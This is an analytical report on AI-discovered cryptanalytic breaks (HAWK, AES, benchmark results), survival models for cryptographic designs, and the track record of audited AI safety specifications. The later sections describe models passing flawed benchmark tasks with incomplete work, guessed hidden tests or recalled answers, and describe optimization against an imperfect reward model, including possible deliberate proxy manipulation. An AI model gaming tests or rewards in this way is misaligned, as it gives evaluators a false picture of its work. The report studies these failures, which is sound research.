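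A symmetry of a lattice is a rotation or reflection that moves its points onto each other. HAWK's lattice has some obvious symmetries that don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew another symmetry could shrink the unscrambling problem to half its size or less, which would roughly halve HAWK's security in bits. But they didn't show how to find one, and said their work provided confidence in the assumption behind HAWK. HAWK's designers had already revised that assumption once, after Luo and colleagues found a symmetry in 2024 that broke the original version.

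Mythos Preview found a way to get the missing symmetry. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack, which works roughly like this:

1. Build a second, smaller lattice from the public key. HAWK's lattice is made of polynomials, and this step uses the effect of replacing x with −x in each of them.
2. Find the shortest distance between points in the second lattice. This is normally very hard, but the second lattice is almost a plain square grid, and a method from 2023 is faster on such grids.
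3. Work out the missing symmetry from the answer.
4. Use van Gent and Pulles's method to recover the private key.

The second step takes most of the computation, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is 129 for HAWK-256, 257 for HAWK-512 and 513 for HAWK-1024. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for all three. The last two rows are measured in logic operations, as NIST does.

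| Version | Best attack before | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack is practical only against HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge. It recovers a key in a few hours on one server. HAWK-512 was meant for real use and had to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST puts at 2^143 operations. The new estimate for HAWK-512 is 35 bits lower, so the attack on it is an academic break.

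Doubling the key size would restore the lost security. Even under the new attack, HAWK-1024 is stronger than people had thought HAWK-512 was. But HAWK's main attraction was its small keys and fast signing, and larger keys would remove much of that advantage. The designers had known about the attack since June. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, they withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public.

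HAWK was broken in much the same way as Rainbow, through better use of tools that specialists already had. Mythos Preview, which ran as several agents working together, nearly missed the key idea because the first agent to consider it rejected it as infeasible. A second agent then made it work. Human reviewers may have dropped the same idea, but nobody records the attacks they abandon.

There had been warnings, as there were with SIKE. In a talk about the 2025 result, Pulles said HAWK had "dodged two bullets", meaning two attacks that solve closely related problems but need a feature that HAWK's lattice lacks.

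### A cheaper attack on seven rounds of AES

Mythos Preview's other main result was on AES. The best attacks on seven rounds of AES check guesses against a huge list prepared in advance. One stage of the previous record attack, from 2013, tried all 256 values of a certain byte and looked up each result. Mythos Preview found a way to turn the data into a fingerprint that is the same for every value of that byte, so this stage needs one look-up instead of 256.

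The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other ways to save time. According to Anthropic, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall, depending on how the running time is measured. It still requires the target to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, or about 650 billion billion terabytes of data. It covers no more rounds than before, so AES keeps its security margin of three rounds.

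Preliminary results on other ciphers follow the same pattern. Attacking 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, used to take about 2^86 operations and now takes a few hours at most on a desktop computer. An attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds has also become practical. In both cases, the model reduced the computation needed to attack a weakened version of the cipher that people could already attack in theory.

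At first Mythos Preview made no serious attempt to attack AES. It wrote that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas. If AES's reputation also discourages people, its long record is slightly weaker evidence of security than it looks.

### Recall or rediscovery?

The HAWK and AES results are two successes that Anthropic chose to publish. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic developed with academic researchers, gives a broader picture because it also records failures. Fluri and colleagues tested the five strongest models they could in mid-2026. They gave each model two hours per scheme, provided the scheme's source code and documentation, and didn't let the models search for published attacks.

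| Model | Schemes with a known practical break that it broke (of 49) | Other schemes that it broke in at least one version, usually a weakened one (of 142) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 (65%) | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 (73%) | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 (76%) | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (76%) | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 (86%) | 61 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, broke nine of the 49. About 78 per cent of the successes in the first column exploited flaws in the design, and the rest exploited bugs in the designers' code. When a model failed, it had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time to turn it into a working attack. With sixteen hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49, including SIKE after about nine hours.

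These scores don't show that the models worked out the attacks themselves, because nearly all of the published attacks on these 49 schemes were old enough for a model to have seen them in training. While attacking one of the schemes, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles.

Fluri and colleagues used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, to try to tell whether models were recalling attacks or rediscovering them. An efficient attack on AIMer's core appeared in May 2026, after the reported end of the models' training data. The attacker sees the same secret used with several public values, and the task gets harder with fewer values. The published attack needs only 11. Two of the six models succeeded with 25, using a shortcut that isn't part of the published attack. None succeeded with 15, and none found the published attack's main method. The models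 could do original cryptanalysis, but the best human attack on this scheme was much stronger than theirs.

SpoC is stronger evidence of original work, because no attack on the full design had been published that the AI could have remembered. SpoC keeps an internal state, which starts out containing the key, and repeatedly scrambles it with a fixed, reversible procedure. If there is nothing to encrypt, the 128-bit version skips the first scrambling. An attacker who requests the encryption of an empty message and of a one-block message can work out the whole state after a single scrambling, then run the procedure backwards to get the key. This attack needs no advanced mathematics, only attention to the unusual case of an empty message. Earlier attacks worked only on shortened versions of SpoC or needed a lot of data against a smaller variant.

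Of the 142 schemes in the last column, the five models found a design flaw in the full version of only two, SpoC and KINDI. But two hours is a short time to attack a cipher, and the attack on HAWK took 60 hours.

### A hypothesis falls in October

Cryptographers also rely on general beliefs about which problems are hard. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. In this puzzle, you set n switches on or off to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 an AI system built by OpenAI refuted it by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof.

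The algorithm doesn't by itself break any cipher. The search for an AES key can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem has thousands of variables. An algorithm that takes longer at that size than trying all 2^128 keys is no use to an attacker, even if its running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

The refutation has had some effect on lattice cryptography. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, mentions "slightly subexponential" attacks that use the refutation against structured lattices. CIRG still considers the best attacks on NIST's lattice standards far beyond practical reach.

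### The November attack on structured lattices

CIRG's assessment was mainly about papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. The most prominent describes an attack on structured lattices that would require a large quantum computer. The attack could affect ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for encryption and signatures.

These lattices consist of k components of size n. If n grows while k stays the same, the computation required for the new attack grows roughly as n^(log n), which is far slower than exponential. But the standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security, and the computation required rises very steeply with k. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve how the attack scales with k.

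At the sizes people use, the new attack is much worse than the old ones. CIRG says breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Kyber's designers put the best attack on an ordinary computer at about 2^151. Anthropic found no better attacks for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

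Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised users of the standards to do nothing for now, though he thought cryptographers should reassess the standards' strength. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The result still matters for judging the earlier reviews. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic as saying it lowers "long-term confidence in structured lattices", and CIRG expects improvements soon. Although ML-KEM is unbroken, the result also makes Bernstein's earlier warning about structured lattices, on the cr.yp.to blog, look better founded.

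### The undisclosed findings

The US agencies' announcement of 2 December was about different discoveries. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had come across flaws in cryptography that internet users rely on. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They aren't publishing their methods.

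Nobody has officially said which systems are affected or how much an attack would cost. Valsorda suspects that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected. He thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, because the agencies mention no advance in quantum hardware. The agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which he thinks could describe an attack that is barely practical and very expensive.

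*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other clues. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. According to SMBlog, however, the NSA still accepts RSA, which suggests that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

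If the reports about P-256 are right, this is probably the most serious failure of review in the public record. Cryptographers have studied elliptic-curve cryptography since 1985, and in 2005 the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to it. Unlike HAWK, it protects a large share of internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

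### Checking takes longer than finding

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by generating a fresh HAWK-256 key and seeing whether the program recovers it. The AES attack would take far too much computation to run, so someone has to check the argument on paper. Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic says most of its effort in the following months went into verifying the model's results, and it predicts that human checking will become the bottleneck for the whole field.

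This slows down the most useful kind of warning, which is an academic break. Academic breaks often come years before practical ones, as with SHA-1, but nobody can test them by running them. CryptanalysisBench can score only attacks that finish, so it can't measure progress on results like the one on AES either.

Machine-checked proofs would help, as they already have for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But a person still has to confirm that the theorem expresses the intended claim, and KRACK showed how easily experts can miss a gap in a theorem's statement. Models can also produce convincing but wrong results, which reviewers have to spend time on too.

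### Was the earlier review too thin?

HAWK's reviewers had almost everything they needed to find the attack. The method for near-square lattices was three years old, and the 2025 paper explained how much one more symmetry would help an attacker. NIST seems to have known that its candidates needed more attention. In a December message to NIST's mailing list, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs. SpoC had been public for seven years when it was broken with two queries.

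On the other hand, HAWK failed before anyone depended on it, during a competition that exists to find such flaws. Mythos Preview's attack also wasn't the only result against HAWK that year. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that HAWK as specified lacked some extra security properties its designers had claimed. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would be far faster than Anthropic's on large keys if four unproven assumptions about numbers hold. On this view, review was already working, and reviewers now have a powerful new tool.

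The published results fit both accounts, because the designs had received very different amounts of review. Few people reviewed SpoC and KINDI after NIST dropped them, and each had a flaw that broke the full design. HAWK had received more attention and lost 42 bits of security at its smallest practical size. AES has been reviewed more than almost any other cipher, and it lost about 9 bits on a version that nobody uses. So far, AI has mostly shown how little people had studied the less famous designs.

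A serious weakness in P-256 would be an exception to this pattern, because elliptic curves are among the most closely studied designs in public-key cryptography. It would mean that an AI model can find something that decades of expert attention missed. For now, only people with access to the undisclosed findings can judge whether that has happened.

Outsiders may also find it harder to learn about later cases. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that the agency is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings. Bernstein could calculate failure rates for the NIST competition because people published their attacks. If AI companies find the next flaws and governments keep them secret, a design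 with no published break may already be broken, and outsiders will have less reason to trust its record.

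## What do the records predict for an attacker with ten times the effort?

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws. The attack on HAWK, for example, came from applying known tools more thoroughly, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes an argument by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala that most software never had much technical protection. In his account, the few people who could find its flaws spent their time on more valuable targets. Some unbroken ciphers may have lasted for the same reason, so it is unclear how many would withstand ten times the effort they have faced so far.

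Effort here means skilled thought. Ten times the computing power takes only about 3.3 bits off a security level, which most designs can spare.

### Two models of survival

Bernstein's p(M), the chance of a public break within M months, can follow a curve of any shape. A refined version of his model uses separate curves for fast and slow designs. The curve may also level off below 100 per cent, which would mean nobody ever breaks some designs. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review, calls the share that never fails the "cure fraction".

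Brown (2021), in *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks*, wanted to estimate how much safer data would be under several unrelated schemes at once. He measures time by how much thought people have put into attacking a scheme, and assumes that its chance of still being unbroken after an amount of thought t is

S(t) = e^(−At)

Here A is the scheme's hazard per unit of thought. If A is 0.1 per year of expert work, the scheme has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 37 per cent chance of surviving ten. Each scheme has its own A, which Brown estimates from the amount of thought the scheme has already survived.

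Bernstein objects that this model is hard to test. S(t) always falls towards zero, so every scheme counts as breakable. A broken scheme fits the model, and a defender of the model can explain an unbroken one by saying that people haven't thought about it for long enough.

In reply, Brown distinguished the claim that no feasible attack on a scheme exists from the claim that nobody will find one. Cryptographers tend to confuse the two. Years of failed attempts are decent evidence for the second claim but weaker evidence for the first, because nobody can try every possible algorithm.

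Even a trusted cipher can have a fast attack that is useless in practice. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) gave strong evidence that there are algorithms that break AES-128 and P-256 in far fewer than 2^128 operations. But these algorithms depend on huge tables of precomputed values, and producing the tables would take at least as much work as an ordinary attack.

Brown calls an attacker "prescient" if they find every attack that exists. He imagines one who travels forward to the day when the public discovers an attack, then comes back and uses it. He assumes such an attacker could break anything, so his model estimates only the risk from attackers with limited resources. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that he treats all cryptography as insecure, but it doesn't make the model testable. To test it, someone would have to specify in advance how A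 varies between schemes, then measure how much thought each scheme received.

### An illustration

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with the 36 post-quantum designs that were unbroken after 5.9 years and supposes that the total effort spent attacking them rises tenfold. If effort accumulates at a steady rate, this is like waiting until the designs are 59 years old, which is another 53.1 years. Three different assumptions give very different results:

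1. **Constant hazard.** Attackers keep breaking the survivors at 0.06 a year, the average rate between January 2019 and November 2023. The share left is e^(−0.06 × 53.1) = e^(−3.19), or about 4 per cent.
2. **One-in-ten rule.** Each design follows Brown's formula, but A is unknown and every value is equally likely beforehand. Integrating e^(−At) over all values of A gives 1/t. The chance that a design which has lasted to T will also last to 10T is therefore (1/10T) ÷ (1/T), or 10 per cent.
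3. **Falling hazard.** Survival follows the Weibull formula, S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k), which Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use to model how long developers take to write software patches. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is smaller.

The constant λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. Two counts are enough to fit both: 48 of the 69 designs were unbroken after 1.1 years, and 36 after 5.9 years. The exponent (t/λ)^k equals −ln S(t), which is 0.363 at the first date and 0.651 at the second. So

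k = ln(0.651 ÷ 0.363) ÷ ln(5.9 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 0.35

Ten times the effort multiplies the exponent by 10^0.35, or 2.24, raising it from 0.651 to about 1.457. The share of the 36 designs that would remain unbroken is e^(−(1.457 − 0.651)), or about 45 per cent.

| Total effort | Constant hazard | One-in-ten rule | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 97% | 91% | 98% |
| Twice as much | 70% | 50% | 84% |
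| Ten times as much | 4% | 10% | 45% |

An attacker with ten times the effort would leave one or two of the 36 designs unbroken under a constant hazard, three or four under the one-in-ten rule, and 16 under a falling hazard.

### Why the data can't settle it

The constant and falling hazards both match the counts at 1.1 and 5.9 years, and their predictions between those dates always differ by fewer than two designs. For December 2020, the constant hazard predicts about 43 designs still standing and the falling hazard about 41, while the actual number was 38. A single paper can break four designs at once, so these differences are too small to show which hazard fits better.

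The constant-hazard result also depends on which years we use to measure the rate. Between December 2020 and November 2023, the hazard was about 0.02 a year. At that rate, about 35 per cent of the designs would survive ten times the effort, rather than 4 per cent.

The one-in-ten rule seems to do badly on the data we have if we measure thought by calendar time. It then predicts that only nine of the 48 designs standing in January 2019 would have survived until November 2023, but 36 did. If the total thought spent on these designs grew by only a third after January 2019, however, the rule predicts exactly 36 survivors. A third seems too little for almost five years of work, but nobody recorded the hours, so we can't rule it out. This is an example of Bernstein's objection.

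Brown's formula is compatible with all three results. If every scheme has the same A, the group's hazard is constant. If A varies, the schemes with a high A tend to fail first and the group's hazard falls. With the right spread of values, it can reproduce either the one-in-ten rule or the Weibull curve. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) similarly explains why things that have lasted longer often have longer futures ahead of them. This can happen even if each thing's hazard is constant, as long as we're unsure what that hazard is.

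Statisticians can also draw a survival curve without choosing a formula, using the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The curve starts at 100 per cent. Each time designs fail, the statistician multiplies it by the share of the remaining designs that survived. For the post-quantum designs this gives

48/69 × 38/48 × 36/38 = 52 per cent

The data set has no observations after November 2023, so there is nothing further to multiply by and the line stays flat, which is an artefact of the method. Taken literally, the flat line would mean that nobody will ever break the 36 survivors, and the 2026 attack on KINDI has already disproved that. The estimate summarises only the study period and gives no information about later breaks.

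More data doesn't always settle whether a rate is constant or declining. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) compares earlier studies of how quickly people find security flaws in software. Eric Rescorla modelled discoveries in two web servers, Apache and IIS, as arriving at a roughly steady rate, while Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a significant decline over 7.5 years in the operating system OpenBSD. Researchers can also change their views, as Ord did in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* when he gave up his hypothesis that AI agents have a constant chance of failing at each moment of a task.

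### More hours and more ability

All three calculations assume that a stronger attacker is like the old attackers with more time. Brown suggests allowing for stronger attackers, including more expert ones, by increasing t. In his formula, ten times the thought has the same effect as multiplying every scheme's A by ten. But expertise doesn't make all schemes easier to break by the same factor. Ten times as many hours on the older attacks would have made little difference to SIKE, whereas Castryck and Decru needed only a day or two once they had Kani's theorem.

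Lohn and Jackson separate speed from creativity in a model of how people and programs find software flaws. The rate of discovery after t weeks is

R = C × t^(−α)

C is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly discoveries dry up. For people taking part in bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, they estimate that C is about 6 a week and α about 0.4. They then consider two improved searchers. One works ten times as fast, and the other works at the original speed but has an α of 0.04, so it is much better at finding obscure flaws. Adding up the discoveries after the first week gives roughly these totals:

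| Searcher | Flaws found in 1 year | Flaws found in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| People in a bug bounty programme | 100 | 420 |
| Ten times as fast | 420 | 1,700 |
| More creative | 270 | 2,500 |

The fast searcher gets as far in one year as the people would in ten. If the people's discovery rate follows a clear pattern, we can extend it to predict what the fast searcher will find. But we can't use the same pattern to determine α for the creative searcher, who finds fewer flaws in the first year but far more over ten.

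Lohn and Jackson also include a simple program that feeds random variations of a file into software until something crashes. It finds flaws quickly at first, but its α is between 2 and 4, and it finds almost nothing new after a few months. Running it for longer, or on more computers, would make the software look increasingly safe while people continued to find flaws.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, give evidence of the same difference between AI models. They asked seven models to find flaws in 12 components of Windows, without giving them the source code or any hints. Each model could write up to three million tokens (short pieces of text) per component, and had to prove each flaw by making Windows crash. The table shows how many distinct flaws three of the models found in each third of their token budget.

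| Model | First million tokens | Second million | Third million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | 116 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | 19 |

GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws in the components with the same budget Grok used to find 25. Grok's results alone might have led someone to conclude that few flaws were left, since extending its decline suggests that ten times the budget would have added very little to its total. Extrapolating from Sol's results could also mislead, because its discoveries fell by more than half in the second period, then nearly doubled in the third.

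The weaker models often looked in the right places. Together, the seven models found flaws in 154 functions (sections of a program). GLM 5.3 examined 113 of these but reported flaws in only 13. Across all 84 runs, the number of functions a model examined barely correlated with the number of flaws it found. GLM also ran nearly as many experiments as Sol (about 12,600 versus 13,300) but caused 76 crashes, compared with Sol's 431.

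These results are only a rough guide to ciphers. A Windows component can have dozens of separate flaws, while one good attack is enough to break a cipher. Each model also had only one run per component in this comparison, so luck probably affected the totals. But the study measures what happens when searchers of different ability spend the same effort on the same targets, and the cryptographic record has no such comparison.

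### What the record can still support

A stronger attacker can repeat every published attack, so the number of designs that survived weaker attacks is an upper limit on the number that would survive stronger ones. For the 69 post-quantum designs, that limit is 35, counting KINDI as broken. The record gives no lower limit. Survival could fall below the 4 per cent in the illustration, which assumes that the new attackers have the same abilities as the old ones.

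Short extrapolations are safer. If the same kind of attacker does 10 per cent more work, between 91 and 98 per cent of the designs survive under all three assumptions. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) gives a similar rule for software, where showing that a routine fails only once in a billion uses takes about a billion tests. Surviving a year of expert attack is fair evidence that a design will survive another month of it, but poor evidence that it will survive another nine years.

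The record may also help in choosing between designs. The designs that were hardest to break before should still be the hardest for an attacker who is only faster, but the order can change completely if the attacker has different abilities, as happened with SIDH in 2022.

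## How have human-audited AI safety specifications held up?

Nobody keeps a public list of AI safety specifications with the dates on which they failed, so we can't draw a survival curve for them. Unlike the 69 post-quantum designs, these specifications differ in kind, and companies keep revising them. The limited evidence comes mostly from people who rechecked a specification and from experiments in which an optimizer worked against a fixed rule.

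### Four kinds of specification

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes in ordinary English how Claude models should behave, and the company uses it in training. It mostly gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. Company staff write and check these documents, and outsiders can criticise them because they are public. But because the documents are written in English rather than code, a person or another AI model has to interpret the wording to judge whether an answer complies.

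Reward functions and test suites are more precise. A reward function scores an AI system's behaviour during training, and a test suite is a set of small programs that check whether software works. Engineers can audit both by reading the code and trying examples. But some reward functions are themselves AI models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Nobody can read these models line by line, so auditors have to judge them by their training data and scores.

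A third approach is to state the requirement mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the AI system stays within them. A program could check the proof, but people would still have to audit the model and the statement. No leading AI company has announced a general-purpose model with such a guarantee, so the closest evidence comes from verified software, where the bugs came from false assumptions behind the proofs.

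A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Other safety-critical industries use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. Most of its reviewers are insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

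Safety cases for AI are too new to have a track record, so nearly everything we know about how audited specifications fail is about tests, rewards and written principles.

### What three reviewers missed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used to compare their models. In each task, a model gets a bug report from a real software project and has to fix the bug. The fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The benchmark isn't a safety constraint, but it is a useful case because OpenAI tracked coding ability partly to judge risk, and few other specifications have had two documented audits.

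In the first audit, in 2024, expert engineers examined 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark. Three people checked each task independently, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the second audit, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

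They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it gave the function any other name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because it covers tasks that a model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for such failures. If the 82 tasks it represents were flawed and the other 362 were all sound, 16 per cent of the tasks the first reviewers approved would be flawed.

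The sample also makes it hard to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Models tend to pass such tests, and the second audit left out tasks that o3 always passed. For a safety constraint, this is the more dangerous kind of flaw, since an optimizer can exploit a check that accepts bad work.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why the company withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, after examining the new benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks. A separate group of engineers also reviewed them, with five engineers per task.

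| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that people re-examined | 138 | 286 |
| Flawed tasks | 82 | 200 according to the AI-assisted review, 249 according to the engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% to 34% |

This time the reviewers did look for tests that accept incomplete work. Such tests were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks according to the engineers, but in 4.1 per cent according to the AI-assisted review. This was the largest difference between the two reviews.

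The scores also suggest that models pass flawed tasks fairly often. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points of the top score, so at least about 10 points came from broken ones.

A model can pass a broken task by submitting incomplete work that the tests accept, by guessing what the hidden tests require, or by already having the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't name, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. Agents can also find such information during a test, which NIST calls solution contamination, giving an example from SWE-bench Verified.

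### Stress tests of written principles

Engineers can't settle an argument about a written principle by running it, as they can with a test, so Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for requests where principles conflict (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025).

The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that would force an assistant to favour one value over the other, along with slanted versions written as if by users with strong opinions. For example, one user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, and the researchers kept about 300,000 that were reasonably different from each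 other.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the twelve disagreed. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

Some of this is unsurprising, because the companies want different behaviour from their models. The more useful test used five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same Model Spec. Three AI judges read the whole spec and voted on whether each answer complied with it. In the table, an answer fails if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

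| Requests (1,000 of each) | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five models give very different answers and all of them fail, it may be that no answer would satisfy the specification. Zhang and colleagues found cases where this seems to be true. For example, when a user asks for information that has legitimate research uses but could also be dangerous, answering breaks a safety principle, while refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions".

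The judges often disagreed too. Any two reached the same verdict between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three scored 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 approved the answer because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attribute most of them to differences of interpretation rather than carelessness.

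The researchers designed every request to cause a conflict, so these percentages don't show how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. Even when all five models fail, the document may not be at fault. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present views from across the range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between that rule and the document's principles on factual accuracy, but the models may simply have disobeyed a fairly clear rule.

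Even so, the study found contradictions that remained in the document after the company reviewed and published it. It also shows that it is much harder to tell when a written principle has been broken than when a cipher has. An attack on a cipher either wins the security game or doesn't, but three capable judges with the full text often couldn't agree on whether a principle had been violated.

### Optimizing against a learned reward

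A flaw in a specification may do no harm until an optimizer exploits it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as optimization against an imperfect reward model increases.

The researchers needed to know the true quality of every answer, but human judgments were too expensive. They used one large reward model in place of the human judge and defined its scores as the true quality. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they optimized a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the large model's score.

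They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model towards answers that the proxy scores highly. The true score followed a simple formula in each case:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the true score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With a high α, the true score rises quickly at first, and with a high β, over-optimization soon cancels the gain.

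Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows the shape of the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, using d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true score (R) |
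|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The proxy's own score goes on rising all the way down the table, so anyone who watched only that score would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss. Any imperfect score is partly noise, so picking the highest score partly selects for lucky noise. This makes the gains smaller than they look but can't by itself make the true score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

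The decline was smooth enough to predict. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it stayed accurate up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimization.

When the researchers used a more capable optimizer, replacing a language model of 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the proxy's score and the true score hardly changed. But they tested only these two sizes. They also warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that were.

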